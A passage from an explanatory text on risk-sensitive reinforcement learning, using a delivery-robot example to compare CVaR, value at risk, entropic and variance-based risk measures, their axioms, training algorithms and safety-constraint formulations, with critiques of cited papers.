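Value at risk at the 5% level does not reflect the danger. Destruction occurs only in the worst 1% of trips, so the trip at the fifth percentile is an ordinary successful delivery, and the direct route scores 90, which is more than its average. The score would still be 90 if the accident caused far more damage. At any level up to 1%, the score falls to 0.

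*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, averages the whole of the worst fraction α. It has two equivalent formulas:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du = \max_b\left\{b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(b-R,\,0)]\right\}.$$

The worst 5% of direct trips consists of the 1% that end in destruction and another 4% that succeed, so CVaR at 5% is (1 × 0 + 4 × 90)/5 = 72 points. For any α above 1%, CVaR is 90 × (1 − 0.01/α). This equals the safe route's 80 points at α = 9%, so the robot takes the safe route only if α is below 9%.

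CVaR is commonly described as the average of the returns below the value at risk. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives this definition for continuous distributions and refers readers to the formula with the maximum for discrete ones. The returns in this example are discrete, so the shorthand gives the wrong answer. At the 5% level, averaging the returns strictly below the value at risk gives 0, and averaging those at or below it gives 89.1. The correct CVaR is 72, because only some of the trips worth 90 points fall in the worst 5%.

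The *entropic risk measure*, also called exponential utility, is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right],$$

where β is the degree of risk aversion per point. This is the measure closest to expected-utility theory. It gives each return the utility $-e^{-\beta R}$, averages the utilities, and converts the result back into the certain number of points that would be worth as much. The direct route's score drops below 80 when β reaches about 0.045.

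| Measure | Setting | Score of the direct route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 89.1 | Direct |
| Worst case | none | 0 | Safe |
| Variance penalty | λ = 0.05 | 85.1 | Direct |
| Variance penalty | λ = 0.2 | 73.1 | Safe |
| Value at risk | α = 1% | 0 | Safe |
| Value at risk | α = 5% | 90 | Direct |
| CVaR | α = 5% | 72 | Safe |
| CVaR | α = 10% | 81 | Direct |
| Entropic | β = 0.01 | 88.6 | Direct |
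| Entropic | β = 0.1 | 45.9 | Safe |

### The level decides the behaviour

Choosing a risk measure does little to determine the robot's route, because nearly all of them can send it through the crowd or around it, depending on the value someone picks for λ, α or β. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) gives a small example in which a controller picks one number to keep a cost low despite a random disturbance. The number that minimises CVaR at one level does not minimise it at any other level. Guarding against the worst 5% of outcomes means doing worse in the other 95%, and the mathematics does not determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

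The level of CVaR is easy to explain because it is a share of the worst outcomes. The parameter of the entropic measure, β, is harder to interpret. Engineers often read the measure as the average minus β/2 times the variance, but Wang and Chapman note that this approximation requires the product of β and the variance to be small. That product is not small on the direct route, and the approximation puts the switch at a β of about 0.227, five times the true value. The approximation fails because it ignores how lopsided the distribution is, and the entropic measure penalizes a 1% chance of losing everything far more than the variance would suggest.

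The level is also hard to interpret unless the designer states what period it covers. If the return covers ten trips, the robot takes the safe route at any α below about 48%, up from 9% for a single trip. Under "CVaR at 20%", the robot can therefore go through the crowd if engineers apply the measure to each trip, but must take the safe route if they apply it to each batch of ten.

### A deposit for the certification agency

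Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a Robot Certification Agency that decides whether a machine may operate. The robot will incur a random monetary cost $Z$ from fuel, repairs, crashes and so on, so high values are now bad. Before the robot starts work, the agency makes its owner deposit an amount $\rho(Z)$ to cover that cost, and this amount is the agency's measure of the risk. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one for the highest possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that any sensible deposit should satisfy, which could narrow the choice of risk measure.

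| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ | A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ | A fixed fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(bZ) = b\,\rho(Z)$ for $b \ge 0$ | Counting in cents instead of dollars changes only the units |
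| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits added up |
| Comonotone additivity | $\rho(Z + Z') = \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ if the two costs rise and fall together | Robots that always do badly at the same time get no discount |
| Law invariance | Equal distributions of cost have equal $\rho$ | Only the amounts and their probabilities matter |

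The first four come from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues called measures that satisfy them *coherent*. The idea has had some practical influence. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. The other measures each break at least one.

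A variance penalty violates monotonicity, the hardest axiom to give up, which says that a cost that is higher in every case must not be rated less risky. In an example from Wang and Chapman, one robot's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and another's is always 1.2. If the agency sets the deposit at the mean plus four times the variance, the first robot's deposit is 0 + 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 and the second's is 1.2, so the agency asks for less from the robot that always costs more. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with four equally likely outcomes, in which raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 and leaving the others unchanged lowers the measured risk.

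The delivery robot can make the same error. Suppose the safe route is closed and λ is 1. The direct route scores 89.1 − 80.2 = 8.9. If the robot gets through the crowd and then loiters for 40 steps before handing over the parcel, it earns 50 points instead of 90, but the route's score rises to about 24.8. The score rises because wasting time on good trips brings their results closer to those of the bad ones.

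Variance penalties also violate positive homogeneity, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Majumdar and Pavone say they satisfy only law invariance, but they also satisfy translation invariance, because adding a constant to every outcome shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

Value at risk violates only subadditivity. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 1% chance of an accident that costs $10,000, and the agency sets deposits equal to the value at risk for the worst 1.5% of outcomes. Each robot alone needs no deposit, but the pair needs $10,000 because the chance of at least one accident is 1.99%. With CVaR at the same level, the deposit is about $6,667 for each robot alone and $10,067 for the pair, which is less than the $13,333 total for two separate deposits.

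The more serious problem with value at risk is that it ignores how large the losses past the quantile are. Majumdar and Pavone compare a robot whose loss is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, to one whose loss is 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a level of 30%, value at risk is 2 for the first robot and 1.99 for the second, so minimising it selects the robot with a 20% chance of catastrophe, whereas minimising CVaR selects the other.

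The entropic measure does not satisfy positive homogeneity, subadditivity or comonotone additivity. With β at 0.03, the delivery robot goes through the crowd. If an engineer doubles every reward without halving β, the robot goes around, although the task has not changed. The 9% threshold for CVaR stays the same under any such rescaling.

### How far the axioms can be trusted

The six axioms together don't determine the robot's behaviour. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that a measure satisfies all six exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. CVaR at 100% is the average and CVaR near 0% is the worst case, so the axioms allow everything from complete indifference to risk to complete aversion to it. A measure that gives equal weight to the average and to CVaR at 5% scores the direct route at 80.55, and the robot goes through the crowd by a margin of half a point.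 Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the weights from how people judge risk in the same kind of task, so the weights would depend on whoever supplies the judgements instead of on the designer.

Using a deposit assumes that costs can be measured in money, which is more reasonable for a cracked chassis than for a pedestrian's broken hip. A deposit large enough to pay compensation does not make the injury acceptable. The agency must also put a price on an injury before it can calculate anything, which is the same decision that made the penalty for failure so hard to set.

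Subadditivity is the most doubtful of the six. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the ground that one robot hedges against the other, because if one fails, the other makes up for the loss. This is true of undelivered parcels and the owner's finances, but not of injuries, because a pedestrian hurt by one robot gains nothing when another operates safely elsewhere. Two robots that each injure someone on 1% of days cause twice as many injuries as one, on average, whether or not those days coincide. Rating the pair as less risky than the sum of their separate risks reflects the owner's steadier total costs, not any added safety for pedestrians.

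Pooling can also leave the agency short of money. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that when insurers merge, capital rules with this property can increase the risk that losses exceed capital, and it argues for value at risk on those grounds. The axiom also compares sums of the same costs, whereas robots that share a pavement can block each other or push people into each other's way, creating costs that neither robot would have had alone.

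Comonotone additivity gives some protection against generous discounts for combining risks, because it requires risks that rise and fall together to be added in full. Robots that run the same policy are likely to share its blind spots, and to the extent that they fail in the same conditions, their combined risk gets no discount. An agency would still have to know that their failures coincide, which is hard to learn from machines that rarely fail.

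Majumdar and Pavone also have doubts about both of these axioms. They consider a humanoid robot whose cost has one part for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what two separate deposits would mean. They ask whether designers should drop both axioms for this kind of low-level control, but think the other four should arguably hold in any application.

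Even those four are open to argument. Positive homogeneity is harmless when only the units change, but it also applies when the losses themselves grow. A loss a hundred times larger might bankrupt an owner who could easily replace a $10,000 robot, and the owner could reasonably regard it as more than a hundred times as bad. The entropic measure reflects this, so violating the axiom seems to be an advantage here. Law invariance rates two policies as equally risky if their injuries are equally frequent and are assigned the same losses, even if one policy spreads the injuries over everybody and the other concentrates them on wheelchair users. These objections don't affect monotonicity, which is reason enough to avoid a plain variance penalty.

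### Yes-or-no events and degrees of harm

The type of harm is a better guide than the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability of an event, suits events that either happen or do not, such as a collision. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR accounts for how severe the event is, so it suits harm that comes in degrees.

CVaR adds almost nothing for the delivery robot. The robot is either intact or destroyed, so requiring a CVaR at 5% of at least 80 points on the direct route is equivalent to requiring at most a 0.56% chance of destruction. The second requirement is easier to read and check.

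Now suppose two policies each hit a person on 1% of trips, one at 0.5 metres per second and the other at 2. A limit on the probability of contact does not distinguish them, although the faster robot hits with 16 times the kinetic energy. CVaR at 1%, applied to impact energy, is 16 times higher for the faster policy. The designer still has to decide whether 16 times the energy is 16 times as bad, and measuring injury would be better than measuring energy.

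Wang and Chapman likewise think the right measure depends on the application. For a self-driving car on an ordinary trip, they suggest penalising the variance of its distance from the planned path. For a crash or near-crash, they would penalise the greatest acceleration the people involved experience, because it affects how badly they are hurt. They reject variance for flood defences because it penalises water levels below the average as much as levels above it.

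### Caution as distrust of the model

So far we have treated the 1% as known, but in practice engineers estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong. This problem is mathematically linked to risk aversion. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) states, in the context of finance, that every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some set of probability models. A robot that optimises a coherent measure therefore behaves as if it cared about the average outcome but did not know which model was right, and assumed the least favourable one. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to robots that make a series of decisions, showing that CVaR equals the expected loss under the worst modelling errors within a given overall limit.

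For a single trip, CVaR at level α is the lowest average return over all models that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At 5% the factor is 20, so the chance of destruction can rise from 1% to 20%, and the average return falls to 0.8 × 90 = 72, as before. At 9% the factor is about 11, so the chance of destruction can rise to 11.1%, and both routes average 80.

This gives the designer a more concrete way to choose α. An engineer who trusts the 1% estimate to within a factor of three needs an α of only one third. The direct route then scores 87.3, and the robot still goes through the crowd. An α of 5% guards against an estimate that is too low by a factor of 20. That is a large margin if the estimate comes from thousands of recorded trips, but it may be too small if it comes from a simulator. The designer may also want a low α because destruction is worse than the points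 reflect, but then a single number has to account for both concerns.

The entropic measure has a similar interpretation even though it is not coherent. *Relative entropy* is a standard gauge of how far one probability model is from another, and *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) recalls that it links the entropic measure to a worst-case average. In the form for returns,

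$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-\beta R}\right] = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\right\},$$

where $P$ is the engineers' model, $Q$ is any alternative and $D$ is the relative entropy between them. There is no fixed budget here. Any model is allowed, but the further it is from $P$, the more points the formula adds back. At a β of 0.045, the least favourable model puts the chance of destruction at about 37%. That brings the average down to 57 points, the distance between the models adds back 23, and the total is the 80 at which the robot is indifferent between the routes.

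None of this covers accidents that the model wrongly treats as impossible. The result, as Akella and colleagues state it, requires any outcome with zero probability in the original model to have zero probability in every alternative. Multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. The model contains no accidents on the safe route, so that route scores 80 at every level of CVaR, and it would still score 80 if lorries regularly reversed across it. Lowering α makes the robot more careful only about the dangers that its engineers included in the model.

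## How is a risk-averse policy trained, and why is it hard?

Any of these risk measures is easy to calculate for one trip with known odds. A robot, however, makes hundreds of decisions in a run and must learn the odds itself. Reinforcement learning handles long runs by breaking them into single decisions, but most risk measures can't be broken down as neatly.

### Working backwards from the end

The standard method begins with the last decision. Nothing comes after it, so the best action is simply the one with the highest expected reward, and this gives a value to every state in which the robot might make that decision. The decision before it is now a one-step problem as well, because the robot only has to add its immediate reward to the value of the state it reaches. Repeating this back to the first decision gives the best policy. The rule for each step is the *Bellman equation*, and the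 whole procedure is called *dynamic programming*. For an episode of fixed length without discounting, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, write the equation as

$$Q_h(x,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_h(x,a)] + \sum_{x'} p_h(x' \mid x,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(x',a').$$

Here $Q_h(x,a)$ is the best expected total from step $h$ onwards if the robot takes action $a$ in state $x$, and $p_h$ gives the probability of each next state $x'$.

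If each of the delivery robot's trips is one step, the best route for each trip can be found by working backward from the last. On the last trip, the crowd is worth 89.1 points and the safe route 80. On the trip before, the totals for both trips are 89.1 + 0.99 × 89.1 = 177.3 for the crowd and 80 + 89.1 = 169.1 for the safe route. The safe route is first worth more on the twelfth trip from the end, by about 0.2 points, so a robot that maximises its lifetime return goes through the crowd on its last eleven trips. Working backward takes twelve comparisons for these twelve trips, instead of checking all 4,096 ways to assign two routes to them.

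A robot that doesn't know the probabilities can learn the same values from experience. In *Q-learning*, it keeps an estimate of $Q$ for each state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state and action it just used a little towards the reward it received plus its highest estimate for any action in the state it reached.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

Working backwards succeeds because the best last action does not depend on how the robot got there. Marthe and colleagues find that other objectives with this property must meet two conditions. First, the robot's preference between two distributions of future returns must not reverse when the same number of points is added to both, because the points it has already earned add equally to both. Second, the preference must not reverse when both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportions,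 because a step with an uncertain result mixes the return distributions of several next states.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous objective that meets the second condition is equivalent to an expected utility. The first condition then leaves only linear and exponential utilities. In finite problems without discounting, the expected return and the entropic measure are therefore the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly, apart from rescaled versions that rank policies the same way. The theorem doesn't cover value at risk, which is not continuous in the required sense, but dynamic programming can't optimise it exactly either, because it violates the second condition.

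The exponential survives because adding $c$ points to every return multiplies $e^{-\beta R}$ by the constant $e^{-\beta c}$, which cannot change which action is best. If the reward $r$ may depend on the next state, the equation becomes

$$Q_h(x,a) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{x'} p_h(x' \mid x,a)\,\exp\!\Big(-\beta\big[r_h(x,a,x') + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(x',a')\big]\Big).$$

With β at 0.04, the route through the crowd scores 82.4 on the delivery robot's last trip, so the robot takes that route. On the trip before, the crowded route scores 112.7 and the safe route scores 162.4, so the robot takes the safe route. However many trips remain, the crowded route cannot score above 115.1, because the 1% chance of getting nothing dominates the sum. This robot risks the crowd only on its final trip, while the robot that maximises the average does so eleven times.

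### Why CVaR needs to know the past

Suppose the robot makes two trips and the designer maximises the 5% CVaR of the total points. On the first trip, the robot goes around the crowd and earns 80 points if the customer is at home, but nothing if the customer is out, which happens 5% of the time. On the second trip, the customer is always at home, and the robot chooses its route.

| Second trip after a miss | Second trip after a delivery | CVaR at 5% of the total |
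|---|---|---|
| Around the crowd | Around the crowd | 80 |
| Around the crowd | Through the crowd | 80 |
| Through the crowd | Around the crowd | 89.1 |
| Through the crowd | Through the crowd | 87.2 |

The best policy under CVaR sends the robot through the crowd if it has just missed a delivery and around it otherwise, although the routes and the odds are the same in both cases. Runs that begin with a miss make up the worst 5%, and CVaR is the plain average of the runs in that group, so the robot takes the route with the higher average, which is through the crowd (89.1 versus 80). After a successful delivery, a crash would put the run in the worst 5%, so the robot goes around.

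This should alarm a safety engineer. The designer chose the measure to make the robot cautious, but the robot accepts a 1% chance of being destroyed because a customer was out.

Bad luck can also make an agent more careful. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) uses a small decision tree in which an agent first receives a random reward, averaging 1. It then has up to two chances to stop with a certain reward or continue for uncertain ones. To maximise CVaR at 10%, it should stop at the first chance if the opening reward was −0.2 or less, and at the second if its total so far is 1.1 or less. In both problems, a policy based only on the current state cannot be the best one.

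### Adding the running total to the state

If the right action depends on the reward so far, one can make that reward part of the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, credit this idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced it for CVaR in 2011. The method uses the formula for CVaR as a maximum over a threshold $b$. For a fixed $b$, the robot minimises the average amount by which its total reward falls below $b$. Because this is an ordinary average, it can be minimised by working backwards, as long as the state records how much more reward the robot needs to reach $b$. The last step is to search for the $b$ that gives the highest CVaR.

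In the two-trip example, the best $b$ is 90. After a miss, the robot needs 90 more points. The crowd route leaves an expected shortfall of 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 and the safe route leaves 10, so the robot goes through the crowd. After a delivery, it needs 10 more points. The crowd route then leaves an expected shortfall of 0.1 and the safe route leaves none, so the robot takes the safe route. A miss on the first trip has probability 0.05, so the overall expected shortfall under the best policy is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and 90 − 0.045/0.05 gives the 89.1 in the table.

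Tracking the remaining budget makes the problem much larger. In one of Kim and Min's experiments, an agent crosses a grid of 80 cells, and the algorithm considers 251 possible thresholds. Instead of one entry per cell and action, the table of values needs one for every combination of cell, action and remaining budget. Marthe and colleagues describe such algorithms as requiring much more computation in practice.

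### The whole run, or each step afresh?

A designer can avoid the running total by applying CVaR at every step to the values of the possible next states, where the Bellman equation takes an average, instead of to the total for the whole episode. In the two-trip example, the route through the crowd then scores 72 on the second trip and the safe route scores 80, whatever happened on the first. The robot goes around the crowd both times, which is probably what the designer wanted.

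When CVaR is applied at each step, its level no longer means much. Suppose a robot must pass two junctions, each with a 10% chance of a hold-up that loses it 10 points. A detour avoids both junctions but always loses 15 points. Over the whole run, the worst 10% of cases are the 1% with two hold-ups and another 9% with one, so CVaR at 10% is a loss of 11 points and the robot stays on the road. Applied at each step, CVaR at 10% treats both hold-ups as certain, a loss of 20 points, so the robot takes the detour to avoid an outcome that happens in 1% of runs. With ten such junctions, it would guard against ten hold-ups in a row, which happen once in ten billion runs.

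If the costs of the steps are independent, subadditivity guarantees that the step-by-step version is at least as cautious as the other. Otherwise it can be more or less cautious. A designer who writes "CVaR at 5%" should therefore say which version they mean, since one can make a robot reckless after bad luck and the other can make it plan for near-impossible runs of bad luck.

### Learning a distribution of returns

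So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. *Distributional reinforcement learning* learns them by estimating the whole distribution of returns that may follow an action, whereas ordinary methods estimate only the average. A common version describes the distribution by its quantiles. With 100 quantiles, a neural network outputs 100 numbers for each state and action, and training pushes these towards the returns at the 0.5th percentile, the 1.5th, and so on up to the 99.5th.

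Training goes as follows. The robot takes a step, receives a reward and reaches a new state. The algorithm takes the network's 100 numbers for the best action in that state, discounts them and adds the reward, which gives 100 guesses at the return of the original action. It then compares each of its old estimates with all the guesses. For the quantile at level $\tau$, an error $m$ (the guess minus the estimate) costs

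$$\rho_\tau(m) = \begin{cases}\tau\,|m| & \text{if } m \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|m| & \text{if } m < 0.\end{cases}$$

At the 0.5th percentile, an estimate that is too high is penalized 199 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. Training therefore lowers the estimate until only about 0.5% of the guesses lie below it. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version of this penalty that squares small errors, and adds a CVaR term for safety violations. The paper reports more successes and fewer collisions than with risk-neutral methods in simulations of a mobile robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles.

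For a single trip through the crowd, the lowest of the 100 numbers should be 0 and the other 99 should be 90. These numbers give both the expected return and CVaR at 5% exactly. With only 10 quantiles, the lowest would sit at the 5th percentile, so all ten numbers would be 90 and the robot's estimate of its returns would not include the accident.

Marthe and colleagues give an upper bound on this kind of error. For CVaR, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps and is inversely proportional to both the number of quantiles and α, so it is ten times looser at α = 1% than at 10%. In a simulated chain of 70 steps with 1,000 quantiles, the actual errors also grew with the square of the number of steps but stayed well below the bound.

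Even if a robot knows the distribution of returns, always picking the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the run still ignores the reward it has already collected. Marthe and colleagues prove that distributional methods can exactly optimise only the objectives that ordinary dynamic programming could already handle, and they say the practical benefit is more stable learning. Ávila Pires and colleagues widen this set of objectives by combining the distribution with the running total of reward, which they call the *stock*. They have tested their agent on gridworlds and the video game Pong, where a single trained agent can aim for different final scores.

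### Following the gradient of CVaR

Other algorithms skip the values and adjust the policy directly. The CVaR version of such a *policy gradient* runs a batch of episodes, sets $b$ at the return that cuts off the worst fraction α, and gives every episode a weight equal to its shortfall below $b$. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to the weights. In symbols, the direction that raises CVaR is

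$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-R,\,0)\;\nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(\xi)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $P_\theta(\xi)$ for the probability of episode $\xi$ under that policy.

Episodes above the threshold have zero weight, so at α = 1% the policy learns from only the worst 10 episodes in a batch of 1,000. All else being equal, an estimate based on a hundredth of the data has about ten times the sampling error, and collecting 1,000 useful episodes would take 100,000 runs. That is tolerable in a fast simulator, but on the delivery robot itself, the ten useful episodes in each batch of trips through crowds would be crashes.

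The second problem is worse because more data does not solve it. If a policy early in training crashes in 30% of its episodes and earns nothing in each of those, the threshold for the worst 5% is 0. No episode falls below 0, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change, even though it could have learned from the 70% of episodes that went well. Cutting the crash rate from 30% to 10% would still leave CVaR at 5% unchanged. Greenberg and colleagues called this "blindness to success" in 2022. They proposed starting with mild risk aversion and increasing it gradually, while sampling more episodes with difficult conditions. In 2025, Mead and colleagues proposed *return capping*, which keeps the successful episodes in the batch but limits their returns to a maximum value.

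Kim and Min attack both problems within Q-learning. In earlier versions with a running total, the agent receives only one signal, the shortfall at the end, and this is zero in most episodes. Their agent learns two quantities instead. One, $g$, is the probability that the episode will finish in the tail. The other, $f$, is the expected remaining return, counting only the episodes that do finish there. The two are linked by

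$$f_t = \mathbb{E}\big[f_{t+1} + g_{t+1}\,r_t\big],$$

so each reward counts at once, weighted by the chance that it belongs to a bad episode. The agent also starts its episodes with randomly varied thresholds, which makes it bolder in some and more timid in others.

On the decision tree, the policy with the best average had a CVaR at 10% of 1.96, while their policy reached 2.45 out of a possible 2.50. On the grid, where the agent slips in a random direction 30% of the time, the risk-neutral policy scored −58.37, theirs scored −55.84 and the best possible policy scored −53.34, so theirs closed about half of the gap. The agent loses about 50 points there for hitting an obstacle and 1 for each move. With scores this low, nearly all of the worst tenth of episodes probably still end in a collision, even under the best policy.

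In the grid experiment, varying the thresholds was not enough to overcome the blindness. When Kim and Min trained the agent from scratch, it still settled on a poor path. It found the safer path only when they first trained it on the behaviour of a risk-neutral policy. Both experiments are small simulations. The theory also assumes that no exact return has a positive probability, so it does not cover the delivery robot, whose scores are 0, 80 and 90, unless someone adds a little noise to them.

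### Training with exponential utility

Exponential utility needs no running total, but learning it from samples brings other difficulties. One is that its Bellman equation takes the logarithm of an average, which differs from the average of the logarithms, so a single observed step gives a biased estimate. Working with $e^{-\beta R}$ directly removes the bias, but rewards then multiply instead of adding, and the numbers quickly become unusable. With β at 0.1, one safe trip worth 80 points becomes 0.0003, and multiplying the values for a hundred such trips gives a number so small that an ordinary computer rounds it to zero.

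In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) have the network store the logarithm of this quantity, and they rescale and clip the updates. They tested four settings of risk aversion on the cart-pole task. The task's physics are deterministic, so risk aversion should not affect the best policy, and any failure to learn must come from the arithmetic. The direct method learned the task with one of the four settings, while their method learned it with all four.

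They then gave three simulated bodies (a swimmer, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant") the choice of moving left or right, and added random noise to the reward in one region. Over ten training runs for each body, the agents mostly kept out of the noisy region and earned more than an earlier exponential method. The agents also roughly matched a method that penalises volatile rewards, and beat it on the ant. Because the noise averaged zero and damaged nothing, the experiment shows that the agents avoided erratic rewards but gives little evidence about how they would handle rare crashes.

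Discounting also shrinks the robot's aversion to future risks, so the best policy changes with time even when the task does not. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) uses an older formulation that applies the same risk aversion at every stage, and proves that two Q-learning algorithms converge to its solution. In the paper's example, a risky action earns 1 point but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that loses 10 points at every step for ever. The safe action earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average slightly favours the risky action, at 0.917 against 0.826 for the safe one. The exponential version values the risky action at −47.59 and the safe one at 0.

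Thoppe and colleagues also claim that their solution optimises the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. This is true when nothing after the first step is random, but not in general, because their equation takes an average and then raises it to the power of the discount factor, when it should raise each value to that power before averaging. Their method is better understood as measuring risk step by step, although in this example both measures lead to the safe action.

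The exponential form can also express the probability of survival. The probability of staying safe for many steps is a product of one-step probabilities, which equals the exponential of the sum of their logarithms. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use this to train an emergency controller for long-run survival, assuming that the regular controller takes the least helpful action. A second, slower learning process then reduces the regular controller's average cost. They test the combination on a gridworld and a simulated car.

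### A walking robot with several levels of caution

All the experiments described so far took place in simulation. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, also tested their policies on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Their training maximises expected return while keeping CVaR above a threshold that moves with the policy's recent returns. The policy therefore still learns from successful episodes, but bad ones get extra weight. In a comparison at α = 25%, this method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended about level with it. Two methods that maximised CVaR alone learned less from their successes.

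Zeng and Dixit trained policies at five levels of α and one with ordinary PPO, using 2,048 simulated robots walking on flat ground. Training took about 15 minutes. They then simulated eight disturbances that the robots had not met in training. The most cautious policy (α = 5%) did best with drifting sensors, delayed commands, rough ground and pushes. The headline figure, nearly twice PPO's average and CVaR, applies only to the first two of these. The 25% policy did best when they varied the friction or mixed up old and new sensor readings, and PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor gains.

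On the real robot they compared three policies on flat ground, on a ramp, and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath:

| Terrain | Result | α = 5% | α = 25% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat | Reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | Success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp | Reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass | Success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
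| Grass | Reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

Both risk-averse policies succeeded more often than PPO on the two difficult surfaces, though the 25% policy was only barely better on grass. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials per policy and terrain, and 15 trials cannot produce a rate of 55%, 70% or 30%.

The success rate also counts harmless failures and potentially harmful ones alike. On the ramp, the 5% policy was unable to climb in about 30% of trials, which wastes time but causes no damage. PPO tended to lose its balance, and a falling robot can damage itself or injure someone nearby. Someone who cares mainly about falls might prefer the 5% policy on the ramp too, even though the 25% policy has a higher success rate.

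No single level was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies as it walked. They used a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly picks from options with unknown rewards and favours those that have worked well or that it has rarely tried. Over seven trials on each terrain, it settled on PPO for flat ground and on the 25% policy for the ramp within about two minutes. On grass it dropped the 5% policy and split its choices almost evenly between the other two.

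The bandit dropped the policy that had succeeded in 85% of trials on grass, because it maximises average reward and that cautious policy earned slightly less per second. The robot was therefore choosing its level of risk using the same objective that risk-averse training was meant to correct. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selector overlooks risk during execution and can pass over safer policies that earn less. The selector must also try a policy before it can reject it. After 1,250 control steps on the ramp, it was still choosing PPO 54% of the time, although PPO had succeeded there in only 30% of trials.

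## What does a safety constraint promise?

A designer who sets a safety limit instead of a penalty still has to decide what the limit applies to. "At most 1% unsafe" could refer to time steps, whole trips or an average over many trips, and a robot can meet one of these limits while exceeding another by a factor of 100. The choice also affects training, because learning algorithms handle some limits much better than others.

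### Four ways to limit the same cost

Besides its reward, the robot now receives a *cost* $c_t$ at every step. In the simplest case the cost is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 if it isn't, so the total $C = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_T$ is the number of unsafe steps in the episode. The designer can limit this total in at least four ways:

| Constraint | Condition | Quantity it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | The average over all episodes |
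| Chance constraint | $P(C > 0) \le \delta$ | The share of episodes with any unsafe step |
| CVaR constraint | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | The average over the worst fraction α of episodes |
| Almost-sure constraint | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | The total in every single episode |

High costs are bad, so CVaR here averages the highest totals instead of the lowest returns.

A decision problem with a limit on expected total cost is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven kinds of limit that researchers use (CVaR is not among them) and find that the limit on expected total cost is one of the most popular. It suits existing algorithms because an expected total cost has the same form as an expected return, so almost the same code can estimate both.

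### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose a step is unsafe when the delivery robot comes within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian. Policy A takes exactly one unsafe step on every trip. Policy B takes no unsafe steps on 99 trips out of 100, but takes 100 on the remaining trip because it gets stuck beside a pedestrian.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 1 | 1 |
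| Chance that a trip has any unsafe step | 100% | 1% |
| CVaR at 5% of the number of unsafe steps | 1 | 20 |
| Highest number on any trip | 1 | 100 |

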